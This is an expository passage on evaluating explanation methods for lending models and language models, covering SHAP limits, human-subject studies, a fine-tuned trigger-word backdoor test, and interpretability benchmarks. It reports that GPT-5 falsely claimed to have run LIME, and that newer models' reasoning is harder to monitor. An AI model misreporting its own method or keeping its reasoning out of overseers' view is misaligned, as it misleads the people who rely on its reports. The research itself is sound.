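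This assumption doesn't fit some credit data. Many applicants have missed exactly two payments, so they share a value with our applicant, and the proof doesn't apply directly. But correlated data create a different problem. Günther and colleagues prove that if two features are always equal, SHAP can be uninformative even for simple models that are constant on each cell of a grid. The SHAP values then depend partly on combinations of feature values that never occur.

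The depth condition also gives less protection than it seems to. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and the proof needs a sample large enough to use them all. Credit models are often sums of many trees. A sum of 500 trees of depth 6, written as a single tree, could have a depth of up to 3,000, and no lender could collect a sample of $2^{3000}$ applications. Such a model falls on the informative side of the theorem, but the lender may learn almost nothing from that.

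Collecting more explanations doesn't help with unrestricted models. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient, SHAP, ordinary counterfactuals and non-overlapping imperfect anchors remain uninformative for any finite number of applicants. A team that explains every decision from last year and averages the results still can't rule out any pattern of predictions for a random sample of new applicants, unless it knows something else about the model.

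### How much this matters for real models

One objection is that nobody deploys a model like $g$ on purpose. Training may favour fairly smooth functions, and an engineer might reasonably consider a smooth function much more likely than an erratic one. The gradient would then be useful evidence, even though it rules nothing out with certainty. Günther and colleagues' definition does not cover this kind of probabilistic reasoning, which they leave for future research. This omission seems to be the biggest gap between their theorems and ordinary practice.

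However, the recipient has to know that the model is simple, because $\mathcal{F}$ represents their knowledge. Neural networks also aren't reliably smooth. Günther and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradients of ordinary image networks are often noisy, whereas networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs tend to have gradients that people can interpret. These findings fit their theorem on gradients, although they proved it for tabular data.

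Exploration and debugging also need much less certainty. When LIME put weight on "Posting" and "Host" in newsgroup posts, the engineers could delete those words and see whether the predictions changed. A misleading hint would have wasted a few minutes of their time, and Günther and colleagues agree that uninformative explanations can be useful in this way. But a refused applicant usually can't run the model and may spend months acting on a bad hint.

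People who can run the model may not need an attribution at all. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which takes about 20,000 evaluations in one of their examples. The cost is easy to estimate for a simple question, such as what share of slightly different applications the lender would refuse. To estimate a share to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to test

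$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

randomly drawn applications. For one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 18,400, and for five points it is 738. The guarantee holds however complicated the model is. But it covers only the share, so a few applications in the region may still get a surprising decision.

*The Query Channel* (2026) argues that the random on/off changes LIME and Kernel SHAP use as queries may fail to recover an explanation even when a simple, valid one exists. A lender with a specific question should therefore test the changes it wants to know about, rather than try to infer the answer from a general-purpose attribution.

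### Stating what is known about the model

These results suggest choosing an explanation method partly by what the lender can guarantee about its model. If the lender can prove a limit on the model's curvature, a gradient supports definite conclusions about nearby applications. If it can prove a limit only on the slope, a counterfactual and its score work better. For example, if a loan of 0.7 scores 3.5 and the slope never exceeds 10, every loan between 0.65 and 0.75 scores at most 4 and would be approved.

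The guarantee has to reach the recipient along with the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes a similar case for counterfactuals, proving that they are uninformative for continuous models unless they come with a guarantee of stability. A weaker guarantee, about monotonicity at the counterfactual alone, isn't sufficient. In the abstract for an invited talk on the results (NeurIPS, 2026), Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper with Günther, questions the legal use of post hoc explanations for complex models and proposes adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to them.

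The lender with decision trees can find the decision for every possible loan size without any theorem. If every other feature stays the same, the score can change only at the loan sizes where some tree splits, so the lender can list those sizes and run the model once at each of them and once in each gap between them. If the result matched the loan model, the letter could truthfully state that the lender would have approved any loan of up to 0.8 years' income, with everything else unchanged. The Shapley values (4, 1) don't support that statement, however precisely the software computes them.

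## Studies of whether explanations help people

An accurate refusal letter can still be useless to an applicant who misreads it. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they understand an explanation and whether it helps them make better decisions, but researchers run few of them.

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of those papers and concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

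The true share is probably higher. The second search looked for a word like "user" or "human" just before a word from a short list that doesn't include "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated with users. By any of these counts, most papers don't test their explanations on people. The tests that exist are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and in many, participants judged little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable.

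### What the studies measure

In the most realistic studies, professionals do their normal work with real data. These studies are expensive and usually small. Recruiting lay people online for a simplified task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, is cheaper. Simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people, are the cheapest option. Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users when they introduced LIME, and some researchers now use language models for this purpose.

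| Outcome | Question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Can people guess the model's output? | Few jobs require it |
| Joint accuracy | How often are people right with the model's help? | Can rise because people follow the model blindly |
| Catching errors | How often do people reject the model's wrong answers? | Someone who rejects every answer gets a perfect score |
| Speed | How long does a decision take? | Faster decisions may be worse |
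| Stated trust or confidence | How much do people trust the model, or feel sure of their decision? | People can feel surer without deciding better |

Joint accuracy and error-catching can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model is right on a share $p$ of yes-or-no cases. A reviewer follows it on a share $r_c$ of the cases it gets right and a share $r_w$ of the cases it gets wrong. The reviewer's accuracy is

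$$A = p\,r_c + (1 - p)(1 - r_w)$$

If the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer follows it in 80% of cases, whether or not it is right, the reviewer is right 68% of the time. If explanations lead the reviewer to follow it in 95% of cases, accuracy rises to 77%, but the reviewer catches only 5% of the model's mistakes instead of 20%. Always following the model would raise accuracy further, to 80%.

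The comparison group matters as much as the outcome. In one study, five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations than when they had neither. The study didn't test them with the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

### Fraud analysts at work

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem in a study of three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer that were hard for its model, an ensemble of decision trees, to classify. They judged 200 payments from the transaction data alone, then 200 with the model's risk score as well, and finally 300 with each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. All the explanations listed six features in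 the same format, so that the analysts would respond to the content and not the design.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |

Half of the payments were fraudulent, so approving everything would have been 50% accurate. With the score alone, the analysts were barely more accurate than that. The explanations seem to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues planned their sample sizes to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

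The analysts also answered a short questionnaire after each explained payment. They rated TreeInterpreter most positively, although they were least accurate with it. They were also fastest with it, so their ratings may have reflected speed. They liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 89.7% of them. Yet the analysts agreed with one another most often when they used LIME, so repetitive explanations may increase agreement without improving accuracy.

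### The same analysts with realistic data

Some of the same researchers reran the experiment with the same three analysts and reached a different conclusion in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). They used the real fraud rate of 15% and 500 payments per condition, and they let the analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp.

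Their main measure was percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses to wrong decisions. Under their assumptions, a legitimate $100 sale is worth $400, because the customer should spend another $300 later. Blocking it costs $80 on average, because there is a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the later $300. Approving a fraudulent $100 sale costs $300.

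| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Regret | Seconds per decision | Decisions they felt sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 24% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 27% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 33% |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 36% |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 | about as with the score |
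| Data, score and irrelevant details | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 | about as with the score |

This time, the score improved accuracy instead of reducing it, but the explanations produced no detectable further improvement. The real explanations did no better than the fake ones. The analysts were also significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

The fraud rate probably explains much of the reversal. In the first study, analysts who saw the score approved about 77% of payments, even though half were fraudulent. Approving most payments makes sense at work, where fraud is much rarer, but it leads to many errors on an artificially balanced sample.

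Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. At a 15% fraud rate, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any row in the table. If all payments were the same size, their regret would be 13.2%, worse than any row.

The confidence column is the clearest evidence that people can like an explanation without making better decisions with it. The analysts were most confident with LIME and lost the most money with it, although the difference in regret wasn't significant. They also rated the quality of their information higher with real explanations than with the score alone.

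The study has only three participants. They saw SHAP first and the fake explanations last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then. With 500 payments per condition, the study could reliably detect a change in accuracy of about seven percentage points, so it is good evidence against a large benefit but can't rule out a small one.

### Data scientists and planted faults

The lender's engineers, by contrast, need to notice when something is wrong with the model. Krishna and colleagues interviewed practitioners about how they choose between explanations, but did not record whether they can use them to find a fault. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this by planting problems in census data about income. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the dataset's average, as badly written software might when filling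 in missing values.

Eleven data scientists received either SHAP plots of a tree-based model or InterpretML's plots of a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The fault in the age data produced an obvious spike at 38, but only four participants questioned it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues but rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the spike, couldn't explain it, and still concluded that it "makes sense". Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

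Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct plots. Overall, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it.

People read InterpretML's plots more accurately than SHAP's and found them less mentally demanding. This is some evidence for readable models, although the two tools were explaining different models. People still made mistakes with both tools' plots, but the study can't show that the plots caused them because no group worked without a tool.

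A smaller, more recent test had a similar result. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, altered a housing dataset by replacing some income figures and swapping the longitude and number-of-households labels. The 21 participants, two-thirds of them computer science students, found the explanations plausible and had high confidence in the model. Only two people found a fault using SHAP, and one did using LIME.

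The newsgroup example seems to conflict with these results because its fault was easier to recognize. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are obviously irrelevant to religion, whereas a spike at age 38 looks wrong only to someone who asks why it is there. The lender could plant a fault in a copy of its model and see whether its engineers find it.

### Accuracy across many studies

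*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports a benefit from explanations in a test of 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions, was 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. When explanations were added, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

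Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Among the 7,706 participants in the comparison of explained with unexplained predictions, explanations improved performance only slightly. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller still. The gains did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of similar examples. The lender therefore has little reason to prefer one of these types for improving people's accuracy.

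Reviews of medical studies report mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, of which five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found better diagnoses in 23 of 34 assessments and greater trust or confidence in 24 of 33. But at least one of these improvements, a rise in diagnostic accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%, came from AI assistance that included explanations, so the explanations may not have caused it.

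Greater trust isn't always good either. In two studies in the first review, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice, which is what a useful explanation should achieve.

The largest recent analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The improvement over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation, but those studies may also have differed from the others in their tasks or their AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn against reading it as cause and effect.

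Whether explanations help seems to depend a lot on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but made little difference when they judged whether reviews were positive or negative. People are very bad at detecting deception, and in one study of hotel reviews they were right only 51.1% of the time without help. Anything that makes them follow a more accurate model will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

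Making explanations persuasive doesn't seem to be enough to help people. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. When shown only the AI's prediction, 24 of 80 participants were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

Money spent on explanations may be better spent on other ways of combining human and AI judgment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studied a scheme that collects a person's judgment and the AI's independently, then has a human tiebreaker decide if they differ. The scheme was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did badly on judging hotel reviews, where the tiebreaker was little better than chance. A lender whose loan officers are reasonably good judges could try this for borderline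 applications, though it would still have to give refused applicants its reasons.

### Legal experts on credit explanations

Lawyers have to judge whether those reasons satisfy the law. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of automated credit decisions, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which describe similar applicants who got a different decision. They collected nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six people.

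The study concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's introductory text, so scholars disagree about whether it is binding. State and colleagues argue that some explanation is necessary either way, because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

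The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they gave too little information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues couldn't conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' judgments depended largely on whether an explanation would help someone exercise their rights. A list of SHAP values could be faithful to the model and still leave an applicant with no idea what to dispute. The experts also raised a conflict of interest, since the bank chooses the explanation and may not want to make its decisions easy to challenge.

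The group was small and hand-picked, so its opinions may not represent the profession's, and they have no legal force. The researchers also designed the study before the EU's AI Act added its own right to an explanation. But if people with legal training struggle to understand an explanation, the lender shouldn't expect applicants to understand it.

### Language models as judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive. One alternative is to have a language model rate the explanations. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step). The model rated each explanation in four roles: a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user without technical knowledge. The explanations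 came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which produces counterfactuals.

SHAP got the highest ratings for faithfulness and DiCE for actionability. GPT-5.4 generally gave its lowest ratings when playing the end user, which is a plausible warning for a lender that plans to send SHAP values to applicants.

To check the ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people online. They compared average human and model ratings of four text explanations on the eight qualities, 32 pairs in all, and found a rank correlation of 0.693. They describe this as strong agreement, but the evidence is weaker than that description suggests.

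The calculation mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. If people and the model both rate every explanation higher for clarity than for transparency, the correlation goes up, even if they disagree about which explanation is clearer. Even if they ranked the four explanations in opposite orders on every quality, the correlation over the 32 pairs would be 0.97 if they put the eight qualities in the same order and the ratings for different qualities didn't overlap.

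For individual qualities, the correlation between people's rankings and the model's was 1.0 for perceived simplicity, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability. The two rankings were therefore nearly opposite on actionability, the quality that matters most to a refused applicant. Each figure comes from only four explanations, which is too few for a firm conclusion, since two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24.

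The check also didn't test the four roles separately, because Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the model's ratings across roles and compared them with those of online participants. It therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4's "manager" resembles a real manager. All the explanations in the check concerned one customer-churn case and came from SHAP or DiCE.

GPT-5.4 received the name of the explanation method and the type of model, but it couldn't run the model to check whether the explanation was right, so its faithfulness ratings may simply reflect SHAP's good reputation. The ratings were almost unrelated to deletion test results (correlation −0.127), although deletion tests have faults of their own.

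A more capable language model might predict people's ratings of explanations better, but even perfect agreement with those ratings wouldn't show that an explanation improves decisions. A model that perfectly imitated the fraud analysts' ratings would have favoured LIME, which gave the analysts the most confidence but also the highest regret. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their method for large-scale screening and don't propose it as a replacement for studies with people.

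The lender could use a language model this way to weed out confusing drafts of its refusal letter. It could then give each remaining draft to a group of volunteers, give another group a letter with no explanation, and ask everyone which of several changed applications the lender would approve. The lender can get the right answers by running its lending model on those applications, so it can count how many people each letter helped and how many it misled.

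## Evaluating explanations of large language models

A lender might use a language model in a lending decision, for instance to check whether an application and a credit-bureau file describe the same person. Explaining that model's answer is harder than explaining a risk score, and most of the tools covered so far must be adapted before they work on it.

### Why tabular and image tools transfer poorly

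A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Some explanation methods rely on small changes to the input, such as lowering an income by 1%. These changes have no natural equivalent in text because tokens are discrete, and no word is 1% of the way from "refused" to "approved". A method can delete a word instead, but this often leaves a sentence that nobody would write.

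The output is also long. A 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer have 50,000 pairs of input and output tokens, and each token of the answer also depends on the ones before it. A common shortcut is to fix the answer $y$ and explain its total log-probability given the prompt $x$:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The drop in the original answer's probability when a word is deleted from the prompt reflects changes in wording as well as meaning. If the deletion makes a lender's model write "declined" instead of "refused", the original answer becomes less probable although the decision is the same. The lender can avoid this by asking the model for a yes or no and explaining only that token.

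Every altered prompt requires another run of the large model. Explaining a single answer by removing 500 tokens one at a time takes 500 runs. Grouping the tokens into 20 sentences reduces this to 20 runs, but computing exact Shapley values for those sentences would still take over a million.

Many models are available only through a company's API, which returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but not gradients or internal activations. Integrated Gradients can't be used on these models because it requires gradients.

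### Three options and the access they need

The lender can attribute the answer to tokens in the prompt, ask the model for its reasons, or use tools to examine the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute as they process text.

Captum has wrappers that apply its existing methods to language models. *Interpreto* (2025) describes an MIT-licensed library for models in the HuggingFace format. The library covers classification and text generation, and can also look for concepts in a model's internal activity. Inseq specialises in attributing generated text, while TransformerLens and nnsight let users read and change a model's internal activity.

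| Option | Access needed | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Removing tokens, LIME, Shapley values | Outputs, preferably with probabilities | Captum, Interpreto, Inseq |
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients | The model's weights | Captum, Interpreto, Inseq |
| The model's stated reasons | Ability to send a prompt | None needed |
| Reading internal activity | The model's weights or activity | TransformerLens, nnsight, Interpreto |

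Most of these libraries are designed to run the model directly, so a lender that uses a model through a company's API may have to write its own code even for removing tokens. The lender should also check each project's recent releases, as it would for SHAP.

The audience narrows the choice further. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches six kinds of method to the people they suit. It recommends only counterfactuals for people affected by a decision. Two of the tools that read internal activity, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders (both explained below), are recommended only for developers.

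### The trigger-word test

XAI-Units, the set of unit tests that exposed the DeepLIFT fault, includes one for language models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and to reply normally otherwise. A good explanation of that reply should therefore point to "Bumfuzzle". They ran five methods through Captum's wrappers, with a blank as the baseline, and measured the share of attribution that fell on the trigger word. (Their appendix divides by the positive attribution on the other tokens only, but a perfect explanation would then have no finite score, so the code probably divides by the total.)

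The more deterministic of the model's two versions was trained harder on the trigger, which damaged its other abilities. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell to 8%, compared with about 50% for the original.

| Method | More deterministic model | Less deterministic model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |
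| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | −0.01 |

The methods rank in the same order on both models, but on the less deterministic one (second column), even the best method put almost all of its attribution on the wrong words. This result is more worrying because that model is closer to something a company would deploy. Both models responded to the trigger every time in a separate accuracy check, so the low scores don't come from a model that ignored it. Lee and colleagues don't explain why the scores were lower on the less deterministic model.

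Shapley sampling's score of 0.67 is odd too. If the reply depended only on the trigger word, the output would change only when that word was added, and Shapley sampling would score 1.00 with any single ordering. Other words must therefore have affected the output in some of the altered prompts, many of which are mostly blank, unlike ordinary text. Shapley sampling was also about ten times slower than the other methods, so Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts instead of 1,000.

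Removing tokens has an advantage here because one word determines the reply. If the trigger appeared twice, removing either copy would leave the other to produce the same reply, so both would score zero. Shapley values would give each copy half the credit. A lender's documents usually include an applicant's name and address more than once, so this could easily happen in practice.

### Why straight lines between words fail

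A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline's embeddings to the prompt's. The points in between don't correspond to any words, and the model wasn't trained on them, so its behaviour there can be arbitrary.

Suppose $t$ is 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 if a blank replaces it, and $w$ does the same for some other word. Let the model's output be

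$$f(t, w) = t + 6t(1 - t)w$$

In any real prompt, $t$ is 0 or 1, so the second term is zero and only the trigger matters. Removing tokens gives the correct attributions, (1, 0). But Integrated Gradients follows the line $t = w = \alpha$, where the slope for $w$ is $6\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, which averages 1, and the slope for $t$ is $1 + 6\alpha(1 - 2\alpha)$, which averages 0. Its attributions are (0, 1), all on the irrelevant word. They still add up to the right total, so the completeness check wouldn't catch the error.

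Lee and colleagues cite work by Sanyal and Ren to suggest that straight-line interpolation is a reason the method scored poorly, but they didn't test this explanation.

### The model's own reasons

Asking a model to explain its answer takes little more work than asking for the answer alone. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on the lender's kind of problem, deciding whether two records describe the same thing. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets, covering subjects such as products, restaurants and invented books. Each model had to give its answer, a score for each feature (either a whole field, such as a price, or a single word), and a changed pair of records that would reverse the answer.

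The models were asked for explanations in three ways: with a plain prompt, with a request to reason step by step, and with ten worked examples. Changing the prompt often changed the explanation. The rank correlation between two explanations of the same pair of records was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for GPT-5.

To measure faithfulness, they removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scoring, and computed the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, a common measure of accuracy. A smaller area is better, as in deletion tests on images. To test the counterfactuals, they ran the changed records through the model and counted how often the answer reversed. They compared the self-explanations with three post hoc methods designed for matching records: LEMON, which is related to LIME, and CERTA and MINUN, which both search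 for changes that reverse the answer.

| Measure | Self-explanations | Post hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that worked, whole fields | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The post hoc methods were significantly better in every comparison, but both measures favour them. CERTA copies values from other records until the model's answer changes, so it returns only counterfactuals it has already tried, and its success rate was always 100%. The self-explained counterfactuals were first attempts. The lender could run each one through the model once and discard those that fail, and most would pass. The faithfulness test favours LEMON because it removes features, much as LEMON does to produce its scores.

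Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated their feature scores, collecting 20 replies from each. GPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, but in several replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb that gives more weight to fields that differ, and said it had not run LIME. Llama's account changed from one record to the next. None of the three had run a formal attribution method, so their scores should be treated as guesses, however precise they look.

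Claude's scores were also much less faithful for wrong answers than for right ones, with a gap of 0.47 under the plain prompt. This matters to engineers looking for faults, who mostly need explanations of wrong answers. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because removing the feature that caused a wrong answer can correct the answer, which raises F1 and so counts against a faithful explanation. But the artefact probably doesn't explain all of it, since the post hoc methods showed almost no gap on the same measure and ten worked examples cut Claude's to 0.09.

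#### Using self-explanations to narrow the search

The post hoc methods needed far more computation because they run the model on many altered records. Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid, Ellmer, that collects self-explanations from all three prompts, keeps the features that most often appear near the top, and tests only those with a post hoc method. It starts with half the fields, or five words, and adds more if the chosen features hold less than half of the total score. With eight fields, keeping four reduces the possible combinations from 256 to 16.

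Ellmer was nearly as faithful as the post hoc methods, differing from CERTA by 0.01 on average. It also used fewer tokens, by up to a factor of ten according to the paper's abstract and by a factor of ten to a hundred according to its results section. Either reduction would matter to a lender that checks thousands of applications.

Ellmer depends on the self-explanations to include the features that matter. If a model relies on an applicant's surname but never ranks it highly, Ellmer may never test the surname. A lender auditing for discrimination should add such features to the list. These results come from short records and yes-or-no answers, so they may not apply to longer documents.

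The reasoning that a model writes before its answer may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that don't depend on what the model writes therefore become more important.

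### Testing tools that read internal activity

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for such tools, with public leaderboards and hidden test data. It has two parts.

#### Finding circuits

The first part of the benchmark tests methods for finding a circuit, the set of components and connections that performs most of the computation for a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The benchmark replaces the activity of everything outside the proposed circuit with the activity from an altered prompt that has a different answer. If the circuit contains everything important, the model should still answer "Mary".

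Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the altered prompt's answer. For a circuit $C$ and the full model $N$, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 3 for the full model, −1 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, then $f$ is 3/4. The main score averages the distance between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. (A second score rewards circuits that make the model perform well, even if they outdo the full model.)

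The simplest baseline is a random circuit. A stronger one, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, and a variant borrows the averaging step from Integrated Gradients. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report how new methods did in a competition based on MIB:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, multiple choice |
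|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Variant with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| New: average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | – |
| New: filtering out unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| New: scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

As with the image benchmarks, a method that leads on one model can fail on another. Arad and colleagues describe all the entries as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines, which is true for GPT-2, where the baselines left almost no room for improvement. But path scoring did little better than a random circuit on Qwen-2.5, and filtering did far worse than the baselines on multiple-choice questions with Llama.

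MIB also includes a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to have a known circuit. For this network, the score measures how well a method separates the circuit's connections from the rest, where 1 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. One version of the averaged-gradient method scored 0.81, while measuring the exact effect of each connection, one at a time, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for similar failures on other tests. The exact method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of changing single connections may not predict what happens when several change together. Occlusion has the same problem when features interact.

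#### Finding concepts

The second part of MIB tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept. For example, when a model adds two numbers, the concept might be the carried 1. For 17 + 25, the tester replaces the activity where the method located the carry with the activity from the same place for 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

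These are the scores for the continent, country and language of cities in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers:

| What the tester swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a layer's activity | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Individual neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions learned with labels | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| New: labels and a nonlinear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |

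A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each one matches a concept. It has been one of the most popular tools in the field, but here its features did slightly worse than the raw neurons, a simple baseline that any such tool should beat.

The new method's gains need more checking. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods can be flexible enough to find almost any concept, including ones the model doesn't use. Running the same search on a network with random weights, as in the earlier randomisation tests, would be a useful control.

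Sparse autoencoders also did badly on *AxBench* (2025), which tests how well a method can steer what a model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut that result. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference. Labels helped in MIB too. But sparse autoencoders were attractive partly because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, so needing labels removes some of their appeal.

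MIB uses models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with very short answers, so a high score is little evidence that a method could explain a page of text from a leading model in late 2026.

### Turning internal activity into text

A newer approach translates a model's internal activity directly into words instead of searching for circuits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes internal activity in ordinary text, and the second tries to reconstruct the original activity from that description alone. Both copies receive a greater reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

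This gives every description a built-in test, but a description with one false detail could still allow a close match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable text, although they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. A correct description can also mention information that the model stored but didn't use for its answer, so the lender would still need to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

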